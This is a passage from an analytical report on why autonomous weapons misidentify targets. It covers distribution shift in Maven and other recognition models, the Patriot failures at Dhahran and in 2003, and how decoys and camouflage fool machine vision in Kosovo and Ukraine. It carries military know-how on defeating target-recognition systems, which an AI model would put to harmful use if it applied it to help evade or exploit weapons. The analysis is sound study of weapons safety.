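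Mantellassi warns that synthetic data can carry over biases from the original data and even reinterpret them. Repeatedly training models on the output of earlier versions can also lead to "model collapse", in which a model no longer reflects the original data distribution and its accuracy drops sharply. Neither his report nor Deng's measures how much synthetic images help or harm target recognition.

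### Drift during a war

A recognition model that works well in the first month of a war may work badly by the tenth. Colijn and Podar mention that military uniforms and surroundings change as a conflict goes on. Crews in Ukraine have welded cages and metal sheds onto their tanks to protect them from drones, so the tanks no longer have the outline that a model learned from peacetime photographs.

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven's algorithms had not been adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks, Manson said in an interview, *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). The Americans gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, partly on the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv, and the software then began to find targets. Across 2021 and 2022, the team cut the number of algorithms for use in Ukraine from more than 1,500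 to about two dozen.

The software still had difficulty with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. It is not clear whether it failed to recognise them as tanks or reported them as working ones. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a wreck for a working tank is wasted on it and may hit people recovering the wounded.

Maven ran on distant servers, where engineers could replace a model overnight, but a munition stored near the front is harder to update. The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* describes a plan to let soldiers and developers adjust models in the field for new missions and environments. Each adjustment would produce a somewhat different model, so the old test score would no longer apply.

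### The Air Force test of 2021

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental program for recognising missiles. The program had performed well in perfect conditions, when the sensor viewed one surface-to-surface missile at an angle. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. According to Defense One, Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" with the new data.

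The 90% was the model's own confidence in its answers. Simpson did not present it as a test result, though people have retold the story as if the Air Force believed the model was 90% accurate. The new data differed in the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles, so the test cannot show which change caused the poor performance. Defense One does not give the number of images, and "maybe about" suggests a rough figure. Simpson attributed the failure to training on the wrong data and thought the Air Force should keep pursuing such software.

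The gap between confidence and accuracy worried him more than the low accuracy. One reason for such gaps lies in softmax, a common last step that turns the model's scores *z* into probabilities:

*p*(label *k*) = exp(*z_k*) / sum of exp(*z_j*) over all labels *j*

The softmax function converts scores of 5 for "missile", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "building" into a 94% probability of "missile". An unfamiliar object might fit all three labels badly and score −5, −8 and −9, but the probability would still be 94% because softmax uses only the differences between scores. Sinha and colleagues note that softmax outputs often give high probabilities to wrong labels when the data is unlike the training data. The probability doesn't show whether an input is unfamiliar, but engineers can add a separate check for this.

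For an autonomous weapon, this undermines the confidence threshold. A commander who trusts a 90% confidence score expects one answer in ten to be wrong, but in the Air Force test about three in four were. Raising the threshold a little would not necessarily have helped, because the model gave its wrong answers high confidence scores.

### Soldiers compared with Maven

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began using Maven for targeting exercises in 2020. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) quotes a Bloomberg feature about one exercise, in which the software scanned satellite images, flagged a disused tank as a potential target and prompted soldiers to confirm it before a message went to a rocket launcher.

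Bloomberg's feature also compared Maven with human analysts. The analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, according to a later summary in Air Force Times. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. Snow was one of these conditions, and Manson's book also reports that the algorithms struggled with it in Ukraine.

Like the Air Force figures, these numbers describe older versions of the software. Air Force Times gives no human score for bad weather, and snow makes identification harder for people too, so the gap in snow could be larger or smaller than the overall gap of 24 points. The summary also omits the false alarm rate, which is needed to work out what share of the reports was right.

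Some users were more positive. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in October 2021 an officer of the same corps said AI had cut decision time in a simulated fight from as much as five hours to one hour while improving accuracy. This can be true even if Maven alone did worse than an analyst, because the software may find objects that a tired analyst overlooks, while the analyst rejects its false alarms. In one case, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the view of a drone that was about to strike. Maven detected him in under a second when the team ran it on the same video. An autonomous weapon has this speed but no analyst to reject false alarms.

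Later public figures are sparse and hard to compare. AFCEA reported that in 2024 the corps' deputy commander gave the Maven Smart System a "C", which is a letter grade rather than a measurement. *Point, click, destroy* mentions ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after Maven's deployment in Ukraine, but doesn't give an exact date. As a rough illustration, a weapon with that false alarm rate and a 60% detection rate, searching five square kilometres containing ten tanks, would report six tanks and 50 false detections. About 11% of its reports would be right.

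Manson said in March 2026 that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on the American drones she investigated, although the algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. She attributed part of the failure to late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting the software to different aircraft, so training data was not the only problem. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times the same year that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. His figure is a manufacturer's estimate from the front. He thinks the technology works well in large offensives against targets in the open.

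### Whether more data would solve the problem

Many engineers would reply that all this shows only that the early data were poor, and there is good evidence for this view. Sinha and colleagues report that training larger models on larger and more varied data often improves performance under distribution shift more than other methods do. They add that even a small unlabelled sample from the new setting can improve performance drastically. The overnight retraining in Ukraine is a military example, although Manson gives no accuracy figures from before and after.

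A simple calculation shows both the strength of the reply and its limit. Under covariate shift, engineers can correct for a changed mix of images by giving each training image the weight

*w*(*x*) = P_use(*x*) / P_train(*x*)

In the snow example, 200 of 10,000 training images show snow, while 60% of the images in use do. Each snow image gets a weight of 30 and each clear one about 0.4, so that the average loss matches the winter campaign. But with so much weight on 200 images, the model will learn any peculiarity they share. If the training set contains no snow at all, P_train(*x*) is zero for every snow image and the weight is undefined. The engineers then need new images or a simulation that reproduces snow accurately.

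More data therefore help most with differences that engineers know about and can collect examples of. An army that expects to fight in winter can photograph vehicles in snow. It cannot photograph modifications that the enemy has not yet made, and if soldiers start to use the same vans as civilians, the picture lacks the information the weapon needs to tell them apart. Deng considers synthetic data useful but writes that they are "not a silver bullet" and that some obstacles are organisational. In the survey he cites, only 29% of US defence personnel said that more than three quarters of the data reached the people who needed them.

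The reply is strongest where there are few kinds of objects and the surroundings change little. A navy can photograph a rival's destroyers for years, and one American defence official told Manson that the United States watches the Chinese military all the time to get training data. But these images are taken in peacetime, when the ships are undamaged and their crews have little reason to disguise them.

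## Coding errors and faulty decision rules

Training produces only part of a weapon's software. People write the code that keeps time, joins radar echoes into tracks, compares each track with the target profile and releases the missile. More training data would not fix a mistake in that code.

A coding error is a place where a program departs from its specification, which states what the program should do. In a specification error, the program follows its specification, but the specification is wrong. An interaction failure happens when parts that each work as specified produce a bad result together. Checking code against its specification finds only coding errors, so investigators can truthfully report that the software worked and still overlook its part in an accident. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, describes this happening after the destroyer USS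 John McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died. The Navy reported that the software had performed flawlessly and blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

The Patriot, an American air defence system that can fire automatically, has failed in all three ways.

### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile struck a US Army barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 Americans and wounded 97 people, and no Patriot missiles were launched to intercept it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The US General Accounting Office investigated for Congress, and its report, *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), traced the failure to how the Patriot battery's computer handled time.

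Once the radar detected an object that moved like a Scud, the computer predicted where a Scud would be at the radar's next scan. It then processed only the echoes from that area, called the range gate. An echo inside the gate confirmed the target. If the gate was in the wrong place, the computer discarded the real missile's echo and the battery had no target.

The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time since the last detection. The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the program multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. Binary arithmetic cannot express 0.1 exactly. It becomes 1/16 + 1/32 + 1/256 + 1/512 and so on without end, much as one third becomes 0.333... in decimals. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, and cutting the series off after 23 binary places leaves a number that is too small by 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.000000095. Each tick of the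 clock therefore came out short by about a ten-millionth of a second. After *h* hours, or 36,000*h* ticks, this adds up to

clock error = 36,000*h* × 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.00343*h* seconds

| Hours running | Clock error | Shift of the gate at 2,000 m/s | Shift of the gate at 1,676 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m | 46 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m | 115 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m | 575 m |

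The battery at Dhahran had run for more than 100 hours, so its gate was over half a kilometre from the Scud. Accounts of the distance differ because they multiply the same clock error by different missile speeds. GAO's table gives 687 metres, which implies 2,000 metres per second, the speed used in the worked exercise *Floating-Point Arithmetic & the Patriot Missile Failure* (2023). But GAO's text puts the speed of a Scud at about Mach 5, or 3,750 miles per hour (1,676 metres per second). Florida State University's teaching page *patriot* uses this lower speed and gives 575 metres, or 570 if one first rounds the clock error to 0.34 seconds.

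The computer scientist Robert Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, pointed out in 1992 that a slow clock alone does not explain the failure. To track a missile, the computer needs the time between two radar pulses, not the time since someone switched it on. If it calculates both times with the same slightly low value of 0.1, the errors almost cancel. With *ε* for 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth, and *t*₁ and *t*₂ for the true times of the pulses, the computed interval is

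*t*₂(1 − *ε*) − *t*₁(1 − *ε*) = (*t*₂ − *t*₁)(1 − *ε*)

For pulses one second apart, this is wrong by a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels about two millimetres.

Skeel found the missing piece in a wartime change to the software. To cope with fast ballistic missiles, programmers had added a more accurate routine for converting clock time. About half a dozen places in the program needed the routine, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The computer then subtracted an old, inaccurate time from a new, accurate one:

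*t*₂ − *t*₁(1 − *ε*) = (*t*₂ − *t*₁) + *εt*₁

With *t*₁ at 100 hours, the extra term *εt*₁ is 0.3433 seconds. The partial correction had made a harmless error dangerous. Skeel does not name his sources, and GAO, whose staff examined the program, does not mention the missing calls to the routine. His account is still more complete, because it explains why the errors did not cancel.

### A warning without a number

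The Army had two weeks' notice of the problem. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours of running. The Israelis had attached data recorders to their Patriots, but American commanders had chosen not to because they believed the recorders could cause an unexpected shutdown.

Project officials told GAO that a Patriot cannot track a Scud once the shift reaches 50%. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so the Israeli measurement of 20% after eight hours implies 50% after 20 hours and 250% after 100. This calculation does not depend on any figure for the speed of a Scud. GAO found that Army officials had not used the Israeli data to calculate the 20-hour limit.

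The officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed other crews did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They corrected the software anyway and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long was too long. A crew that knew the limit could have reset the clock by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army officials blamed the delay on difficulty arranging wartime transport, while *Machine Failing* says specialists gave the upgrade low priority because they did not expect such long running times.

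The clock error explains why the battery did not fire, but the corrected software might not have saved the 28 soldiers, because Skeel also mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

The failure at Dhahran came from the way the Army used the Patriot as well as from a coding error. The Patriot's designers had built it for Europe, to shoot at aircraft flying at up to about Mach 2 and to move every few hours. After eight hours of running, the faulty time calculation would have shifted the gate by only about 18 metres for a target flying at 1,500 miles per hour. The Army kept the system in one place in the desert for days at a time and used it against targets more than twice as fast.

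### The rule that matched a Tornado

Twelve years after the Patriot failed to fire at an enemy missile at Dhahran, Patriots fired at friendly aircraft in the opening weeks of the Iraq war. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a US Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. A British board of inquiry published its findings in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

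The Patriot crew saw an object on their screen heading straight for them, marked as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmitters. The object had met every condition for that classification. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, received no reply, and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

In this case, the code matched the criteria it was meant to apply, but the criteria were faulty. They were based on the many anti-radiation missiles in service around the world, which made them so broad that a Tornado beginning its descent met them. The board concluded that they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

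The board did not publish the criteria, but a simple example shows how many more harmless aircraft a broader rule can match. If a rule sets limits for speed, height and angle of descent, doubling the width of each range to cover more types of missile makes the set of accepted values eight times as large. Eight times as many friendly aircraft would then match if they were spread evenly over speeds, heights and angles. Real traffic is less even, and aircraft approaching a base near the battery will match a rule for descending objects unusually often. With tighter criteria, however, the battery may ignore a missile that Iraq was not known to have.

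The board found that a reply in Mode 4, an encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 successfully before engine start, but the board had no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely cause of the failure to reply was a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The Tornado's crew had no reason to use the procedure for returning without IFF.

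The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although the codes could have helped only if the fault had left the Tornado's Mode 1 working. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew contacted headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and had little information about the wider air traffic.

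The crew had about a minute to decide. A US Central Command report cited by FlightGlobal gives them less than a minute, with up to 50 tracks to monitor. FlightGlobal also says that the newly trained operators fired at a range of 25 kilometres. According to the British board, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. A momentary match was therefore weak evidence, but the crew's training had taught them to engage early and trust the system, and waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real.

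### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success across the whole campaign. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of these engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. Patriots also shot down the Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members in all. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

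The board's figures show that even very rare mistakes can kill. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 Patriot units. If every unit had observed every sortie, there would have been about 2.5 million chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft, and two wrong engagements would amount to about one in 1.2 million. The true number of chances was lower, but the board also put it in the millions. As a share of Patriot engagements, the error rate was much higher. Two of the 11 engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft, a high share because there were only nine enemy missiles to fire at.

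Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The board also criticised the air defence systems for sharing too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Finally, it criticised the Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace full of friendly aircraft.

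The Patriot's automatic mode came from an older weapon with a different task. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), who worked with the system for more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist for the US Army, reports that one of the contractor's engineers told him they had adapted the firing logic from Safeguard. Safeguard was a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. It was meant to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war, where there would be few friendly objects to hit and commanders would accept great risks. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, among airliners and friendly jets, so code that correctly carried out Safeguard's specification could still be wrong for the Patriot.

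When the Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, it advised units not to use the automatic mode. That changed in 1991 because Scud attacks left little time to respond. Hawley says he warned developers in 1992 about relying on the mode, and that similar mistakes later occurred in operational tests. He is recalling his own advice, but he recorded it in a working paper that year, long before the shootings.

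### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. They ordered batteries to stay in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system could select a target but not fire at it.

In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference between radars then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so a ready launcher would fire at the false track without another order, and the first available one did. The Patriot interceptor switches on its own radar seeker as it nears its target. This one found no ballistic missile at the predicted location and detected the F/A-18 instead.

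Apart from the false track, each part of the system worked as intended. The launcher fired when it was ready and had a target, and the seeker steered towards the object in front of it. The standby order had also worked until someone lifted it. The new safeguard had changed what a familiar command did, and the officer either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

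Hawley's account differs somewhat from the Defense Science Board's summary, in which Patriots fired at an aircraft identified as a ballistic missile rather than at empty sky near an aircraft. The board's full report is classified, and the board warns in the summary that it often had too little data to establish the exact causes. Hawley's account is more detailed and explains how a missile could hit an aircraft that the Patriot crew had perhaps never meant to engage, but it is one expert's reconstruction.

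An Army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thinks this was hindsight, since the crews had done what they were trained to do.

### How safeguards add new failures

The F/A-18 shooting is an example of what UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) calls a hidden interaction, an effect of one part on another that operators cannot observe directly. The paper applies the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, it is hard to tell which part has failed. In a tightly coupled one, the parts have no slack between them, so a disturbance in one passes at once to the next. Operators may also disbelieve correct instruments, as they did during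 the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, when they rejected some readings because the values did not fit their idea of how the plant could behave.

*Machine Failing* describes a military case from the same year. Computers falsely reported a large Soviet nuclear attack after someone inserted data from a training tape just as a circuit in a ground station briefly failed. The United States began preparing to retaliate before discovering the mistake.

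Backups add complexity, and the UNIDIR paper argues that they can cause accidents. Ten components form 45 pairs, and adding two backups makes 66. The components in most pairs will never affect each other, but engineers have to confirm this. Backups can also encourage people to take more risks, for example by leaving a weapon in automatic mode because its launchers are on standby.

How designers connect a backup sensor matters as much as whether they add one. Two sensors might each miss 5% of targets and raise a false alarm on 1% of other objects, with their errors independent. If either sensor can trigger the weapon, it misses only 0.25% of targets, but its false alarm rate rises to almost 2%. Lowering the confidence threshold has a similar effect.

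UNIDIR compares Perrow's view with that of researchers who study "high reliability" organisations, such as aircraft carrier crews and air traffic control centres. These researchers hold that good design, training and constant attention to small failures can prevent serious accidents, and that overlapping parts can make a system reliable even if each part is not. The carriers' record supports this view, but the methods rely on experienced people who can notice trouble and step in, and an autonomous weapon is built to work without such people. UNIDIR's evidence comes mostly from nuclear plants, spacecraft and aircraft autopilots, so it supports a warning about autonomous weapons better than it supports an estimate of how often they will fail.

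The paper also questions the common belief that designers can keep a weapon safe by inspecting and changing its code. Someone reading the Patriot's code could have learned that a ready launcher in automatic mode would fire, but not that an officer would give the order while thinking of something else. Learned components are even harder to inspect, and they can fail in combination with a rule that people wrote. For example, if a retrained recognition model scores every object slightly higher, a confidence threshold chosen for the old version will let more false alarms through, even though the model and the threshold rule could each pass a separate check.

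### One mistake in every copy

A software mistake is present in every weapon that runs the software, whereas a soldier's misjudgement usually affects one engagement. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) warns that a faulty autonomous weapon could go on attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and that many weapons of the same type could fail at once. A person who approves each attack can stop after the first mistake. How many weapons fail together depends on what triggers the fault. The Patriot's clock error grew with the time since each battery's last restart, so batteries restarted at different times would not all have lost their targets at the same hour. But if a rule misclassifies a certain type of aircraft, every battery using it will make the mistake as soon as that aircraft appears at the height and speed that trigger the error.

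Recent friendly-fire incidents may have different causes from those of 2003, even where the outcomes are similar. New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* links a non-fatal incident in 2026 to the dangers of military AI. A retired service member who had served in Kuwait told the magazine he was puzzled about how it could have happened, but his puzzlement is no basis for calling it a software failure. The evidence for a software fault is stronger in the Gettysburg case.

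### Where the mistakes begin

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that brittleness, the tendency of automated systems to fail in unfamiliar situations, is a problem of design, not of operators. *Machine Failing* makes a similar case in more detail. It cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90% of the decisions relevant to safety were made at the concept stage, before anyone wrote code. Under the usual "waterfall" method, contractors move in sequence through requirements, design, coding and testing, and soldiers try the product only near the end, when changing it is slow and expensive. The article recommends developing software in short cycles, with soldiers involved from the start.

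This fits Dhahran well, because a programmer who had spent a week with a Patriot battery in the desert would have known that crews left the system running for days. It fits the Tornado case less well. The British board faulted the classification criteria, but it also faulted training, flight routes, the instructions for aircraft without IFF and the rules of engagement, most of which the software's designers did not control.

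Short software update cycles carry their own risk. The Army modified the Patriot's software six times between August 1990 and February 1991, partly in response to what crews learned about Scuds, an approach close to the one the article recommends. According to Skeel, one of the wartime changes left the program with two ways of calculating time.

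## Decoys and camouflage

The Patriot's mistakes in 1991 and 2003 happened without enemy interference. An enemy can also make an automatic weapon fail by changing what its sensors detect, and the cheapest ways of doing this are older than computers. A decoy is an object made to look like a target to a sensor. Camouflage makes a real target look harmless or blend into its surroundings.

### What a decoy has to copy

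A weapon compares measurements with its target profile, so a decoy only has to produce measurements that match. An aerial camera measures brightness and colour, and the software looks for an outline in them. A thermal camera measures the heat that surfaces give off, and a radar measures how strongly an object reflects its pulses, which depends on shape as well as size. Three metal plates joined at right angles reflect a pulse straight back to its source, and small sailing boats carry such reflectors so that ships can see them on radar.

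In Kosovo in 1999, Serbian forces built dummy tanks from wood and plastic sheeting. Observers reported that some contained pans of water (Los Angeles Times, 1999), which warmed in the sun and apparently helped the dummies imitate a tank's heat. A dummy like this could match a target profile that specified a warm patch about seven metres long and three and a half metres wide, and from high enough up, a log looks like a gun barrel. A soldier walking past would see that the dummy had no engine or crew, but software can use such details only if its designers included them and the sensor can resolve them.

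A decoy builder doesn't need to know anything about the weapon's software, unlike someone who computes a pattern to fool a particular recognition model.

### Hiding a target and presenting a false one

Hiding a target causes a missed detection, so the target survives and the attacker loses search time, but a reusable drone can return with its bomb and try again. A decoy causes a false alarm, which wastes a munition and can leave the attacker with a wrong count of the enemy's remaining forces. NATO lowered its figures for Kosovo partly because some of the targets it thought it had hit were decoys, according to CBS News (1999).

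Adjusting the confidence threshold cannot reduce both missed camouflaged tanks and false alarms on decoys. The weapon in the earlier table detects 95% of targets and raises a false alarm on 1% of other objects. If camouflage lowers a tank's average score to halfway between those of ordinary objects and ordinary tanks, and a crude decoy has the same average score, the weapon reports 37% of each as targets. Lowering the threshold until the false alarm rate on ordinary objects is 5% raises both figures to 63%, while raising it until that rate is 0.1% reduces both to 13%. The weapon needs another kind of information to distinguish the tanks from the decoys.

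### Dummy tanks in Kosovo

*Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* (Castle, 1999) describes NATO's postwar investigation of 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. Investigators found 26 destroyed vehicles on site and validated another 67 strikes from other sources. They classed 19 reports as duplicates, could not confirm 60, and found that nine strikes had hit decoys. Confirmed decoy hits made up 5% of the reported strikes. If all 60 unconfirmed strikes had also hit decoys, the share would be 38%.

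Citing an unpublished earlier report, The Independent later said that fake tanks made of black logs on old lorry wheels took many more hits than real ones, and that pilots repeatedly "destroyed" a bridge of polyethylene sheeting 300 metres from the real bridge. The claim about tanks contradicts NATO's count, since even 69 decoys would be fewer than 93 real vehicles. It fits better with the Serbian commander's claim that he lost 13 tanks, or with the 14 that Newsweek reported. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000) replied that Newsweek had relied on a survey of wreckage made weeks after the war, when the Serbs had had time to remove damaged vehicles. The magazine belongs to an association that supports the US Air Force, so it was not neutral.

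Human pilots made these attacks, and the figures do not show how often the decoys deceived them. Haun (2019), in *Attacking Fielded Forces*, describes 28 missions he flew over Kosovo in an A-10 attack aircraft. He stayed above 10,000 feet to avoid ground fire and searched with binoculars. Pilots at that height could hardly tell a decoy from a tank, and they often didn't try. They struck whatever they found, and if it disappeared when the bomb hit, it had probably been a decoy. Haun argues that striking without checking makes sense when targets are rare and bombs plentiful, because a wasted bomb is a smaller loss than a tank that gets away.

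### The Marines and the DARPA robot

Squad X, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, developed software to detect people approaching a squad. Marines walked around in front of its sensor for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach and touch the robot undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. Phil Root of DARPA told the story to Paul Scharre for his book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* recounts it. WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023) adds that the pair under the box giggled audibly the whole way.

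The software had learned what a walking person looks like, and nothing in its training data looked like a rolling person or a moving box. A human sentry would probably have found a box with laughter coming from it more suspicious than a walking man. Distribution shift also caused problems for the Maven models in the Philippines, but here the Marines created the shift deliberately, in only a day and with no technical knowledge.

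Eight successes are a small sample. If the attempts were independent, a system that detects 31% of such approaches would still miss eight in a row about 5% of the time, and the attempts by Marines who moved in pairs were not independent. Task & Purpose gives no detection rate for Marines who simply walked up to the robot, so the test can't show how much the disguises helped. Scharre told the magazine that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023.

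### Tyres on Russian bombers

In 2023, satellite images showed car tyres on the wings and fuselages of Russian bombers at Engels air base, which Ukrainian drones had attacked many times. Around the same time, Ukraine began using cruise missiles with infrared imaging seekers, which find a target by comparing the scene below with stored images. The War Zone's *Russia really is using tires to protect its bombers from attack* reported that the tyres may break up the heat pattern these seekers look for, but that nobody knew how well the method worked.

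The Defense Post's *Russia Covering Warplanes With Tires to Confuse Ukraine Missiles* (2024) reported a possible explanation for the tyres from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command. Moore said in September 2024 that if someone puts tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane." The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) treated this as confirmation of Russia's purpose, but Moore called it a "classic unclassified example" and cited no test. The remark is good evidence that image recognition has this weakness, but weaker evidence that tyres have ever protected a bomber.

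Moore mainly worried about how slowly armed forces update their models. If they need six months to retrain a model to recognise planes with tyres, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. The overnight retraining of Maven for Ukraine suggests that six months is not a technical minimum, but missiles already in storage can't use a new model until someone loads it.

The Russians also painted outlines of Tu-95 bombers on the ground at Engels. One image shows them beside a real Tu-95 with tyres on it, so a missile might have recognised a painted bomber more easily than the real one.

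### Decoys and self-guiding drones in Ukraine

In June 2026, Russian trucks with zebra stripes appeared in occupied Ukraine. Ukraine was attacking supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front with drones that included the American Hornet, which reportedly dives by itself at an object its operator has selected. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas told RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* that the stripes make a truck look unlike the images engineers used to train the software. He said people can easily see through the disguise, but a model would need thousands of images of striped vehicles to do the same, and the Russians could then change the pattern. Another truck soon appeared with black and white swirls.

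Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy told RFE/RL that a model trained on military buses should not extend what it has learned to school buses. A model that identifies military trucks by green paint and the "Z" symbol of Russia's invasion can miss a repainted truck. Engineers could train the model to ignore paint altogether, but it would then also match civilian trucks of the same shape, which use the same roads.

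Ukrainian analysts cited by the news agency UNIAN think the stripes make almost no sense against machine vision. They point out that navies in the First World War used dazzle paint against optical rangefinders, and that modern algorithms work on different principles. Their argument doesn't address Humphreys's narrower claim that striped trucks are missing from the training images. Testing the Hornet's software on striped and plain trucks could settle whether the stripes work, but neither side has published such a test. The developers' agency Brave1 said that Ukraine was adapting to new camouflage but declined to give details.

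By November 2026, Russian troops were also placing pickup trucks beside roads with uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026) says they are probably meant to distract drones with machine vision, but that there is no reliable data on their effect. UA.News' *Occupiers are placing dummy machine-gunners on old cars to distract Ukrainian drones* (2026) also gives this as the presumed purpose. Russian military bloggers claim that a newer drone, the Hornet-2, identifies targets independently, while Brave1 says that a human always authorises a strike.

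A better-documented success involved a drone that probably had a human pilot. On 26 January 2026, a Russian BM-35 drone hit an F-16 fighter at a Ukrainian airfield, but the unit that launched it later admitted that the aircraft was a dummy, according to Večernji list's *Neugodno iznenađenje* (2026). The drone's video showed that the aircraft had drooping wings and an air intake of the wrong shape. The newspaper describes the BM-35 as a first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its camera, and does not suggest that software chose the target. Russian troops have also hidden radio antennas inside artificial trees made of foam and plastic mesh in the hope that Ukrainian drone operators will overlook them, according to News Maven's *Russia makes fake plastic trees to hide its antennas* (2026).

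Airborne decoys are meant to deceive air defences. Russia's Gerbera, a simplified drone made of plywood and styrofoam, often flies among armed drones to draw fire. Ukraine uses decoys in the same way, so that real drones can pass while the defenders reload, according to two unnamed Ukrainian military sources quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russians discover Ukraine uses decoy drones, just like them* (2025). A Ukrainian commander has since claimed that his side flies jet-powered decoys that resemble cruise or ballistic missiles on radar, according to Dagens' *Russia faces a new challenge as Ukraine reveals clever strategy*. Outsiders have not verified the claim, but such decoys would be well suited to deceiving an air defence system in automatic mode, which identifies targets largely by speed, height and radar echo.

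### What a decoy costs the attacker

El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026) reports that some replica aircraft from Chinese makers cost only a few hundred dollars. RFE/RL gives a reported price of $6,000 for a Hornet, while Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години* gives about $4,600. If a $500 replica draws one Hornet, the attacker loses 12 times as much as the defender at the higher price and about nine times as much at the lower one. Because the defender also pays for decoys that nobody attacks, it breaks even if one in 12 draws a Hornet at the higher price, or about one in nine at the lower. No source reports Hornets striking these replicas, and models that give off heat or radio signals presumably cost more.

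The attacker's side of the calculation looks different. Let *p* be the chance that an object is real, *V* the value to the attacker of destroying a real one, and *M* the price of the munition. An attack is worthwhile if

*pV* > *M*

If destroying a truck is worth $60,000 to the attacker, a $6,000 drone is worth sending whenever the chance that the truck is real exceeds 10%. The attacker can then afford to hit nearly nine dummies for every truck. This calculation illustrates Haun's argument and shows why cheap drones weaken the economic case for decoys. It assumes that every object is either a target or a dummy. On a road with civilian traffic, a mistaken strike can kill civilians, which is far worse than wasting a drone.

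Decoys are more effective when the attacker has few munitions. Suppose an attacker has ten missiles, and the defender parks ten fighters among 30 perfect replicas. If each missile strikes a different aircraft at random, the attacker destroys 2.5 fighters on average instead of ten, and the replicas cost the defender about $15,000. With 40 missiles, the attacker could hit everything on the airfield. El Español also notes that decoys force Ukraine to use intelligence resources to check each target. An autonomous weapon saves that effort only if it can check the targets itself.

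### Combining sensors

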